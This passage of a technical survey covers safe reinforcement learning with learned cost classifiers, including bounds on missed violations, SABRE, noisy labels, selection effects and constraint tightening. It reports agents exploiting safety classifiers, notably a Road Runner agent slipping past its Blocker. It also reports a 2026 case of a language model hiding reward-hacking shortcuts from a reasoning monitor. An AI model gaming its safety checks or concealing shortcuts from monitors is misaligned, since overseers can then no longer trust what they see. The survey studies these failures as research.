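They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for ordinary chatbot answers looked light-tailed, although a test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with an unusually high reward. If a policy produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats, because the text's log-probability was about −1,340. A KL penalty does protect against text that improbable. If every missed violation were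 as unlikely, a KL divergence of 3 nats would allow missed violations in only 0.3% of outputs, instead of 59%. However, these tests measured learned rewards, and the severity of real harm may have a heavier tail.

Limiting the largest density ratio $M$ works even for heavy tails, because the average of a non-negative quantity can then rise by at most a factor of $M$. The policies in the table have ratios of 5,000 or more. A limit of 20 would keep the average harm to at most 40. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, a limit on the *Rényi divergence*, is enough for many heavy tails. This family of measures runs from the KL divergence at order 1 to the logarithm of $M$ at infinite order. Limiting the divergence at any order above 1 gives a finite bound for the tails their theorem covers. These are tails that fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$, including heavy ones with $\theta$ below 1,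 but not the slower $1/x^2$ in the table.

### Labels from the new policy

The bounds need $M$ or the KL divergence only because the labels came from a different policy. If raters judge a sample of the optimized policy's answers, they can count its missed violations directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model. They note that collecting fresh feedback during training helps but is costly and often impractical. Their method uses existing data and a stronger penalty based on the average density ratio.

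Fresh labels describe only the policy that produced the answers. If training continues, the policy changes again, and the developer has to bound the change since the last round of labelling. Suppose they train in five rounds and allow each answer to become at most twice as likely in each round. Missed violations can double from 0.2% to 0.4% in the first round and reach 6.4% after the fifth. Measuring them after every round would reveal the increase, but the developer would have to retrain the classifier on the new labels or stop training to prevent it.

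### SABRE: asking where classifiers disagree

An algorithm can request labels for cases whose safety is uncertain before it acts, instead of having people label whatever the policy happens to do. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, which does this for robots and other systems that act in a series of steps. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must avoid stairs and electrical cords. Between runs, a *safety oracle*, such as the robot's owner, can label whether an action would be safe in any situation the robot has seen.

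SABRE starts with a set of possible safety classifiers and proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps only the classifiers that agree with every label so far.
2. It allows a policy only if all the remaining classifiers call its actions safe.
3. Among the allowed policies, it trains one to reach situations where the classifiers disagree about some action.
4. It runs that policy, asks the oracle about the disputed actions, and discards the classifiers that were wrong.
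5. After enough repetitions, it looks for the allowed policy with the highest reward.

The robot never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, and this holds with certainty. Because the oracle is always right, SABRE never discards the true classifier, so every policy it allows takes only actions that the true classifier labels safe. The safety guarantee contains neither $M$ nor $\varepsilon$, because it doesn't depend on how often a policy visits each situation. The final policy is also nearly as good as the best safe one, though only with high probability.

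A medical example shows why this takes few labels. Suppose an assistant must learn the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol, and knows that 3 g is safe and 6 g is not. Each possible classifier is a single limit between those doses. By asking each time whether the midpoint of the remaining range is safe, the assistant can locate the limit to within 0.01 g in nine questions. In a small simulated task, SABRE earned a near-optimal reward over 7,000 runs and asked about only about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered. It took no unsafe actions, while an ordinary algorithm took many.

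Besides correct answers, SABRE needs an initial set that contains the true classifier and at least one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on these assumptions a major limitation. The assumptions would be hard to meet for a chatbot. A set of neural networks large enough to include the true classifier would probably disagree about almost every new answer the chatbot might give, so the chatbot could do little except refuse.

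### When the oracle makes mistakes

A single wrong answer can invalidate SABRE's guarantee. Suppose the true limit for paracetamol is 4 g, and the oracle wrongly labels 4.5 g safe. SABRE then discards every limit below 4.5 g, including the true one. It never queries 4.2 g, because all the remaining classifiers classify it as safe. Its later queries are all above 4.5 g, and the oracle correctly labels those doses unsafe. These answers are consistent with a limit of just over 4.5 g, so the mistake goes undetected.

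False alarms can be dangerous too. If a robot is told that exactly one of ten aisles has a hole in the floor, a false warning about aisle 3 rules out every classifier except the one that puts the hole there. The robot will then drive freely through the other nine aisles, even though one of them has the hole.

With a flip rate of 5%, the chance that nine questions all get correct answers is only 63%. Taking the majority answer of three independent raters on each question raises this to 94%, but does not guarantee that every answer is correct.

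Some recent experiments test noisy feedback. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model writes its own safety rules from yes/no warnings. The experiments add false alarms at random, but every real danger still triggers a warning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) flips safe/unsafe labels in both directions before training a policy, and finds that performance declines gradually as the noise increases.

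*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives a safety guarantee even when labels are noisy. Its algorithm fits a statistical model similar to logistic regression, so a wrong label shifts the estimate instead of ruling out the true constraint. The algorithm then acts on a pessimistic estimate of safety, both at the current step and later in the run. Because the labels can be wrong, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

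They also drop SABRE's assumption that a safe action is always available, since a driver going 100 km/h has none when a wall is one metre ahead. Instead, they assume a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly, that changes the situation only slightly at each step. They also assume that the features describe safety well enough for the model to be correct, and that the noise is independent and averages to zero. Occasional misclicks by raters might come close to meeting this noise condition, at least after adjusting for the flip rate, but errors from a shared misconception would not.

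## How optimization finds the errors in a learned cost

The bounds on missed violations describe the worst that an optimized policy could do. How close training comes to that worst case depends on what it rewards and how widely it searches. Training compares many policies by their estimated reward and cost, so an error that makes a harmful policy look safe also makes training more likely to select that policy.

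### Picking a winner from a hundred candidates

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies and a limit of 1.0 on the average cost. All 100 have a true cost of 1.2, so none of them should pass. The developer estimates each policy's cost from a sample, with a standard error of 0.1. A policy passes only if its estimate falls at least two standard errors below the truth, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is

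$$1-(1-0.023)^{100}\approx 90\%.$$

With ten candidates it would be 21%. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 0.95, so the winner doesn't even look borderline.

If sampling noise caused the error, a fresh test will probably catch it. The winner passed by luck on one set of prompts, and its chance of passing on a new set is again only 2.3%. This is why HC-RLHF keeps its test prompts out of training.

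A fresh test doesn't help if the error lies in the cost model. Suppose the model consistently scores one candidate 0.25 too low because of that candidate's style of answer. The candidate's average learned cost is then 0.95 on any large set of prompts, and adding prompts only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

In practice, both kinds of error occur together. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the candidates, the lowest estimate averages about 0.85. A fresh test of that candidate would average about 1.02, still below the true cost of 1.2, because it removes the sampling luck but not the cost model's error.

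The effect is much weaker when many candidates are safe, unless the unsafe ones earn more reward. Suppose 50 candidates have a true cost of 0.8 and the other 50 have a true cost of 1.2. About 49 of the safe candidates and one of the unsafe ones pass, so a developer who picks at random from those that pass has a 2% chance of picking an unsafe policy. But if every unsafe policy earns more reward than the safe ones and the developer picks the highest reward, the developer will pick an unsafe policy whenever at least one passes, which happens 68% of the time.

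### When harmful answers earn more reward

The same thing happens inside a single policy, because training chooses between answers as well as between policies. Harmful medical answers might earn more reward because people prefer a definite dose to a list of questions about their other medicines. The effect of this preference is easiest to calculate for a policy that reweights the reference policy's answers:

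$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(R(y)-\lambda\hat c(y))/\beta}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\hat c$ is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ is the penalty on flagged answers, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference policy. Raising $\lambda$ shifts probability from flagged answers to all unflagged ones, including violations that $\hat c$ misses.

The next table applies this formula to the medical assistant. The reference policy gives 180 flagged and 20 missed harmful answers in 10,000, along with 98 false alarms. All harmless answers earn the same reward, harmful ones earn more or less than that, and the price is set so that exactly 1% of the optimized policy's answers are flagged:

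| Extra reward for a harmful answer | Missed violations | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 × β | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 × β | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 × β | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 × β | 3.9% | 4.9% |

The developer sees a flagged share of 1% in every row. When harmful answers earn no extra reward, the constraint works, and the true share of harmful answers is below 1%. When they earn $3\beta$ more reward, the true share is more than twice what it was before optimization.

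A smaller $\beta$ has the same effect as a larger difference in reward, because only the ratio of the two matters. A developer who relaxes the KL penalty to make the assistant more helpful therefore moves down the table, even if people's preferences haven't changed.

### Constraint, penalty and minimization

Developers can use a learned cost in several ways, and some put more pressure on its errors than others. Suppose the medical assistant can answer in one of four styles:

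| Style | Reward | Flagged | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with no questions | 10 | 3% | 3% |
| Detailed, after asking about other medicines | 8 | 1% | 1% |
| Calm and vague | 7 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Refuses every question | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The classifier is accurate for the first two styles. It misses most of the harm in the vague answers, and it also misses the harm done by refusals, such as failing to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

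If at most 1% of answers may be flagged, optimization selects the second style, which has the highest reward within that limit. The vague style has a lower learned cost, but lowering the learned cost further has no benefit once the limit is met.

A fixed penalty rewards every reduction in the learned cost, however low that cost already is. If the penalty is below 1 point of reward per percentage point flagged, the first style scores highest and the assistant exceeds its limit. Between 1 and 1.25, the second style scores highest. Between 1.25 and 35, the vague style does, so a developer who doubled the penalty from 1.2 to 2.4 to be careful would double the true harm. The Lagrangian method avoids this by adjusting the penalty until the policy meets the limit, which in this example means a penalty between 1 and 1.25.

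Directly minimizing the learned cost selects the assistant that refuses every question. Minimization ignores reward, so harmful answers gain no advantage from being liked. It selects the answers that the cost model scores lowest, whatever the reason for the low scores. With a graded score like the one in Safe RLHF, it would keep lowering the score long after every answer was on the safe side of the cut-off.

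A constraint removes the incentive to lower the learned cost for its own sake, but maximizing reward still pushes the policy towards any harmful behaviour that the cost model misses. If the vague style earned a reward of 8.5, it would beat the second style on both reward and learned cost. The best policy within the limit would then use the vague style for about 71% of answers and the first style for the rest, and 2.3% of its answers would be harmful.

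### Refusing and standing still

Refusals can also hide harm in an average. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of the assistant's substantive answers and never flags a refusal. If the assistant refuses 80% of questions, only 1% of all responses are flagged, but people who get an answer are in as much danger as before. Reporting the refusal rate and the flagged share of substantive answers would reveal this.

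Robots can similarly satisfy a constraint by not moving. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that sample many possible plans, keep the best ones and sample more plans like them. In one simulated task, a forbidden disk blocked a lane, so a robot had to cross the disk or leave the lane to reach its goal. A planner that put feasibility first did neither in 20 runs, so it never reached the goal.

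Fixed penalties did no better at keeping the robot safe while letting it make progress. With the same weight on both rules, the robot entered the disk in all 20 runs at every weight from 0.05 to 2. At a weight of 5, it mostly stopped moving and reached the goal only twice. Giving the disk 25 times the weight of the lane kept the robot out of the disk in every run, but finding that ratio took tuning.

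In that task, standing still was the only way to obey both rules. In a second task, where the robot pushed a block, some plans obeyed both rules and reached the goal. The feasibility-first planner left the block an average of 21 pixels from a nearby goal and 88 pixels from a distant one. It broke each rule in less than 4% of steps in both cases, so its violation rate alone would not have shown how much farther the block ended up from the distant goal.

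### Road Runner and Pong

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest early example of a policy exploiting a learned safety classifier. Saunders and colleagues wanted a reinforcement learning agent to learn Atari games without ever causing a "catastrophe", an outcome a human overseer considers unacceptable. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked dangerous actions. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. They set its cut-off low, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

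In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Reinforcement learning agents were already known to die on purpose in this game, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where an agent that hasn't yet mastered the second level can score more points.

At first the Blocker worked, and deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed there because the position looked unlike the others. The agent could learn this behavior without knowing anything about the Blocker, because it tried actions at random, and those that got past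 the Blocker and earned points became more frequent.

Saunders and colleagues then looked for mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker:

| | Deaths per frame | Roughly one death every |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Blocker trained on the original labels | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker trained on the corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

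Twenty minutes of checking reduced deaths by a factor of 20. For Road Runner and another game, Space Invaders, part of the cleaning was checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the recorded label. This finds suspicious labels quickly, but it can't find a mistake that the Blocker has learned to reproduce. The corrected Blocker still let through about 100 deaths per million frames, and the experiment doesn't show which of the corrected labels had made the exploit possible.

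In Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every attempt, including those of agents with different designs from the one it had learned from. It even stopped an agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone by rewarding it for going there.

The Pong result shows that even an agent with a strong incentive can exploit a learned cost only if the cost has an error the agent can reach. The forbidden zone in Pong depends on little more than the height of the paddle, so a very small network could learn it from 120 labelled catastrophes, whereas in Road Runner the agent can die in many more ways.

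In Pong, a fixed penalty also failed for a reason unrelated to label errors. Saunders and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty larger than any score it could gain but without blocking its actions, and the agent never completely stopped entering the zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it stopped getting penalties, and further training gradually erased what it had learned. Even after the blocked agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Its attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice of actions.

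Collecting examples of catastrophes takes more labelling time as an agent becomes safer. In Pong, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic early in training. A person needed 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophic zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

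### Overoptimized reward models

The best-known experiments on optimizing against a learned score concern rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

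When they chose the best of $n$ answers, the gold score's improvement followed a simple curve,

$$\text{improvement}=D\,(a-bD),\qquad D=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks at $D=a/(2b)$ and disappears at $D=a/b$, so a policy with four times the KL divergence of the best one has lost the whole gain. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

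Those experiments maximize a learned score, which corresponds to minimizing a learned cost. A constraint puts less optimization pressure on the cost model once the policy meets the limit, but the reward model remains under full pressure. Kwa and colleagues later showed that a decline isn't inevitable when errors are light-tailed and independent. In Road Runner, however, the errors depended strongly on reward, because the missed deaths were the ones that earned points.

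### Underestimated future costs

Optimization can make costs look too low even when every recorded cost is correct. Many algorithms for robots learn a *cost value function*, which estimates the total cost that will follow from an action, so that they can judge the action without waiting for the run to end.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain why these estimates come out too low. When a policy is over its limit, training favours the action with the lowest estimated cost. If $Q(a)$ is the true future cost of action $a$ and $\epsilon_a$ is an error with an average of zero, then

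$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_a\bigl(Q(a)+\epsilon_a\bigr)\Bigr]\le\min_a Q(a).$$

For example, if ten actions all have a true future cost of 20 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest estimate averages 15.4. This is the same selection effect, but over actions instead of policies. The underestimate can also build up over a run, because each step's estimate uses the next step's estimate.

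Gao, Ding and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the estimates with average costs over 1,000 simulated runs. Both algorithms they tested, constrained policy optimization and the PID Lagrangian method, consistently underestimated future costs during training.

One remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores recently visited unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The size of this extra cost depends on how far the estimates have been from the costs observed in actual runs. In eight simulated tasks, MICE reduced violations during training and earned rewards similar to or higher than those of most methods it was compared with. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3, so a more pessimistic estimate wasn't reliably safer.

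The simulator supplied the costs without noise, so these experiments tested errors in predicting future costs, not errors in human labels. MICE corrects its predictions by comparing them with observed costs. If those costs come from a classifier that misses certain collisions, the corrected predictions will accurately forecast the classifier's output but still omit those collisions.

### More candidates for a learned hazard critic

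A recent experiment with robots found no increase in missed violations when choosing from more candidates, although the selection effect suggests there should be one. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a policy generates several possible actions at each step. A *hazard critic*, a network trained to predict whether a violation will follow, rules out the actions it classifies as unsafe. The robot then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

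Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions from 1 to 64 on five simulated tasks. Costs are shown as a fraction of the limit:

| Task | 1 candidate | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Hopper | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three other tasks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

More candidates mostly meant lower cost. With only one candidate, the robot has to take that action even if the critic rejects it. With 64, the critic is more likely to accept at least one, and it was accurate enough for this to help.

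But in three tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that the critic had accepted the action in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation later in the run. Later actions may have caused some of these violations. The candidate test used five other tasks, so the experiments don't show how a critic with a known rate of missed violations responds to a wider choice of candidates.

The limited search probably explains much of the result. The policy had learned to generate actions close to those in its training data, where the critic's predictions are most reliable. The 64 actions it generated therefore didn't differ much. But the Road Runner agent had millions of frames in which to move away from the examples its Blocker had learned from.

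The rewards show weak signs of the selection effect. Going from 16 to 64 candidates lowered the actual reward on all five tasks, for example from 0.83 to 0.79 on Hopper, even though the robot chose the highest *estimated* reward from a larger set. Overestimated rewards could explain this, but the differences are small, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that on Walker a larger set may favour less hazardous actions that earn less reward.

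### Noise that makes a planner too cautious

Errors in a safety signal can also make a system too careful. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested this with their own planner, TierCEM, which discards plans that break the most important rule, then those that break the next, and so on. A robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving its workspace. They ran each condition five times:

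| Condition | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance to disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 0.23 | 0.67 | Reached the goal safely |
| Learned safety signal | 0.23 | 0.68 | Reached the goal safely |
| Signal learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | Stopped short |
| Exact distances with random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | Stopped short |
| Exact distances, wrong model of motion | 0.23 | −0.27 | Broke a rule in three of five runs |

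With a noisy signal, the robot stayed further from the disk than it did with exact distances and never reached the goal. This may be because the planner scores a plan by its worst step, so a single error can make a safe plan look dangerous. If the noise is independent at each of eight steps and has a standard deviation of 0.35, the worst error in a plan averages about −0.5. A plan that stays 0.4 from the disk would then usually look as if it entered the disk. Picking the best of many plans favors errors that make a plan look safer, but that effect seems to have been smaller in this test.

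A cost summed over a run would behave differently, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out. The third condition also depends on luck, because a network trained on only half the workspace has to extrapolate to the rest. Here it predicted that safe areas were dangerous, but the opposite error would have let the robot drive into the disk.

The wrong model of motion was more dangerous because it affected the robot's actions as well as the evaluation of its plans. The planner's estimate of the robot's speed was wrong, so the robot could clip the disk even when its plan stayed clear.

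Learned predictions don't always lead to caution. In another experiment by the same researchers, on the block-pushing task, avoiding the obstacle ranked above staying in the lane. TierCEM entered the obstacle in 0.5% of steps when it had exact information and in 10.4% when it used learned predictions. The learned version predicted both the motion and the rule violations, so the experiment doesn't show which predictions caused the increase.

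### Training on a model's written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a case in which optimization made a safety signal less informative. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, such as a shortcut that earns a high score without solving the task. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning.

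The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

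Judged by the reasoning alone, hacking would have appeared to fall by more than half. A monitor reading the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The case involves a model's reasoning rather than a budget on a cost learned from human labels, so it doesn't show how often constrained training has the same effect. But the incentive resembles the one behind missed violations. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut and the reward it earns, or by still using the shortcut without mentioning it.

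### When to expect exploitation

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the error repeats. Suppose one classifier has a random 10% chance of missing a harmful answer each time it sees one. Every harmful answer then has an average learned cost of 0.9, and rephrasing it makes no difference. Another classifier also misses 10% of harmful answers, but always the same ones, such as overdose advice in a calm tone. Those answers have a learned cost of 0, and training can make them more common. The two classifiers have the same accuracy on the reference policy's answers, but only the second lets the policy meet the constraint by switching to harmful answers that the classifier misses.

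Random label flips mostly average out in a large dataset, though a network can memorize individual wrong labels in a small one. Raters who share a misconception repeat the same error however large the dataset is.

Optimization also has to reach an error before the policy can exploit it. A short training run, a strong KL penalty or a small set of candidates keeps the policy close to behaviour in the cost model's training data. A longer run or a new kind of task can remove that protection even if the cost model doesn't change, as in Road Runner, where the exploit appeared only after millions of frames.

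Comparing reward with violations can help distinguish exploitation from ordinary mistakes. Before the Road Runner agent found its exploit, the death rate spiked a few times, but reward fell whenever deaths rose. The Blocker had failed during those spikes, but the agent had no reason to repeat the deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent had learned to score points by dying. If true violations and reward rise together, a developer has good reason to suspect that the policy is exploiting the cost model.

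With a learned cost, the developer can see that pattern only by having people judge answers that the classifier passed. In the medical example, a random sample of 500 unflagged answers from the reference policy would contain about one missed violation. If harmful answers earned an extra reward of $3\beta$, a sample of the same size from the optimized policy would contain about 20, even though the classifier would still flag exactly 1% of all answers.

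## Tightening the constraint as a hedge

People who judge the optimized policy's answers can find violations that the learned cost missed, but they have to start again whenever the policy changes. A developer can also allow for missed violations in advance by *tightening*, or enforcing a stricter constraint than the intended one. For example, the developer of the medical assistant might limit flagged answers to 0.5% in order to keep harmful answers below 1%.

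### Which errors each kind of tightening covers

| Kind of tightening | What changes | Error it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower budget | The policy may produce fewer flagged outputs | Missed violations, up to a share the developer knows in advance |
| Lower cut-off | The classifier flags outputs with lower scores | Harmful outputs that scored just below the old cut-off |
| Upper confidence bound | The limit applies to the estimated cost plus an allowance for uncertainty | Errors from having too little data |
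| Highest cost in an ensemble | Several cost models score each output, and the highest score counts | Mistakes that at least one of the models avoids |
| Limit on the worst cases | The limit applies to, say, the costliest tenth of outputs | Serious harm hidden by a low average |
| Calibration on held-out labels | Labels kept out of training determine the cut-off | A cut-off that misses more violations than the developer expected |

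In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues constrain training with an upper confidence bound, which they compute by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average learned cost. This protects against a sample of prompts that happens to give a low average cost, but not against a cost model that consistently scores some harmful answers too low.

In the ten robot runs described earlier, the cost model gave the worst run a cost of 12 instead of 60, and the learned average met the budget of 5. A limit of 5 on the costliest tenth of runs would still have ruled out this policy. The limit would have made no difference if the cost model had given the worst run a cost of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

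### How large the margin has to be

The share of harmful answers is at most the flagged share plus $M\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of missed violations under the reference policy and $M$ is the largest density ratio. To be sure of keeping harm within $d$, the developer therefore has to enforce a budget of

$$d-M\varepsilon.$$

For the medical assistant, $d$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2%:

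| $M$ | Missed violations, at most | Budget left for flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 4.0% | None is low enough |

Lowering the budget reduces flagged answers but not missed violations, so once $M$ is above 5, even an assistant with no flagged answers could exceed the limit on harm. In the earlier example where harmful answers earned an extra reward of $3\beta$, 4.9% of answers were harmful when 1% were flagged. Cutting the flagged share to zero would lower the harmful share only to 4.0%.

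A lower budget can increase harm if nothing limits $M$. In the earlier comparison of four styles of medical answer, training with a budget of 1% selected the careful style, which asks about other medicines first. With a budget of 0.8%, the best policy gives calm, vague answers a quarter of the time, and the share of harmful answers rises from 1% to 1.25%. With a budget of 0.2%, all the answers are calm and vague, and 2% are harmful.

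Setting the margin also requires an accurate estimate of $\varepsilon$. If raters wrongly approve 15 of the 20 missed violations, as in the earlier example, a developer who knows that $M$ is 4 will underestimate $\varepsilon$ and set the budget at 0.8% instead of 0.2%. Up to 1.6% of answers could then be harmful.

When $M$ is too large for any budget, the developer has to reduce either $M$ or $\varepsilon$. The simplest way to keep $M$ small is to leave the reference policy unchanged and redraw any answer the classifier flags. No answer then becomes more than 1.03 times as likely, and only 0.21% of answers are harmful, but the assistant is hardly more helpful than it was before training. To allow more training, the developer needs a smaller $\varepsilon$, which requires better labels or a lower cut-off.

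### The price of a lower cut-off

The price depends on how well the classifier's scores separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Suppose the two groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original cut-off catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers from the reference policy, lower cut-offs would give:

| Harmful answers caught | Missed violations | False alarms | $M$ at which the budget reaches zero |
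|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 98 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 243 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 980 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 2,963 | 500 |

Going from 90% to 95% adds about 15 false alarms for each additional harmful answer caught, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds about 1,100. The limit on flagged answers also becomes harder to meet. At the 99% cut-off, the classifier flags almost 12% of the reference policy's answers, most of them harmless, and the assistant has to avoid nearly all of those to stay within the 1% limit.

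In the bell curves, missed violations are assumed to score higher than most harmless answers, which may also make the task look easier than it is. For example, raters approved the advice to take St John's wort, so a classifier trained on their labels would score it like ordinary answers about herbal remedies. A cut-off low enough to catch it would flag those answers too.

### The case for leaving a margin

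The main argument for tightening the constraint is that a missed violation can do much more harm than a false alarm. If the assistant wrongly refuses a question about hay fever tablets, the user can usually ask a pharmacist, but someone who takes ten times the normal dose of insulin on the assistant's advice may die.

A margin also sacrifices little reward when there is slack. If the most helpful assistant has only 0.1% of its answers flagged, lowering the budget from 1% to 0.2% changes nothing. When there is no slack, a small margin reduces reward by roughly its size times the Lagrange multiplier, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calls a shadow price for harmfulness. In the example with four styles, each percentage point of budget is worth 1.25 points of reward just below the 1% limit, so a margin of 0.2 percentage points reduces reward by 0.25 points.

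Larger margins can reduce reward much more. When Li and colleagues tested a lower limit, policies trained with the standard comparison model lost more than half their reward.

### A margin for uncertain preferences

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) calculates the size of a margin, and how much it lowers the objective, when the constraint comes from human comparisons. The algorithm is offline, meaning that it works from a fixed set of comparisons, here from two groups of people, and can't ask for more. It maximizes the first group's average reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence, while keeping the second group's average reward above a floor $J$. For example, a hospital might maximize usefulness to patients in general and set a floor for patients with kidney disease. A floor on reward works like a ceiling on cost with the sign reversed.

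The algorithm estimates each group's reward from its comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. Statistical theory then supplies an error radius $w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated reward for the second group is within $w$ of the true one. The conservative version of the algorithm raises the floor by this amount:

1. It returns a policy only if the policy's estimated average reward for the second group is at least $J+w$.
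2. The true average is at most $w$ lower than the estimate.
3. The true average is therefore at least $J$.

Without the raised floor, the true average could fall short by as much as $w$, plus a small amount if the optimization stops early.

With the tightened constraint, the first group's reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about $2\lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. One $w$ comes from the margin. The other comes from estimation error, because the best policy's estimated reward may be too low by $w$, so it can appear to violate even the original floor. Two smaller terms account for errors in the first group's estimated reward and for stopping the search for $\lambda$ early. If a policy meets the raised floor when $\lambda$ is zero, only the errors in the first group's reward remain. With a fixed set of features, collecting four times as many comparisons roughly halves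 $w$.

The guarantee assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that both groups choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It also assumes that the reference policy gives every possible answer some probability, and that the algorithm knows the mix of prompts and computes averages exactly. The floor also needs a zero point, which comparisons don't supply. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring an *improvement* over the reference policy would avoid this problem, though that is a different constraint.

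If the assumed form of the reward is wrong, $w$ has to include that error too, and more data may not reduce it. More comparisons also can't correct a mistake that most of the patients share, such as not knowing that ibuprofen can damage their kidneys.

Latham and Moharrami also ran an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the policy chose between two recorded answers to each prompt. They maximized the learned safety score while requiring the learned helpfulness score to be at least −0.647. The helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648 on the training data and was −0.629 on the test data. They note that these scores don't establish true welfare.

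The experiment used the ordinary constraint, not the conservative version, which would probably have certified nothing. The fitted weights were so large that the paper's main formula for $w$ reaches its maximum of about 232, while the estimated difference in helpfulness between the reference policy and the most helpful choice of answers was only 0.34.

### When no policy fits within the margin

If no policy reaches the raised floor, Latham and Moharrami's algorithm stops without returning one, which can happen even when the original problem has a solution. A policy that beats the true floor by more than $2w$ prevents this, but a smaller margin may not. A developer can safely refuse to certify a policy, but a robot in the middle of a run still has to choose an action.

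Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, solve this problem for robots by providing a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is known to meet the budget, perhaps from a simulator or old recordings. It also learns a model of how the robot moves, along with an estimate of how uncertain that model is in each situation. To predict future cost, it adds a penalty for this uncertainty at every step:

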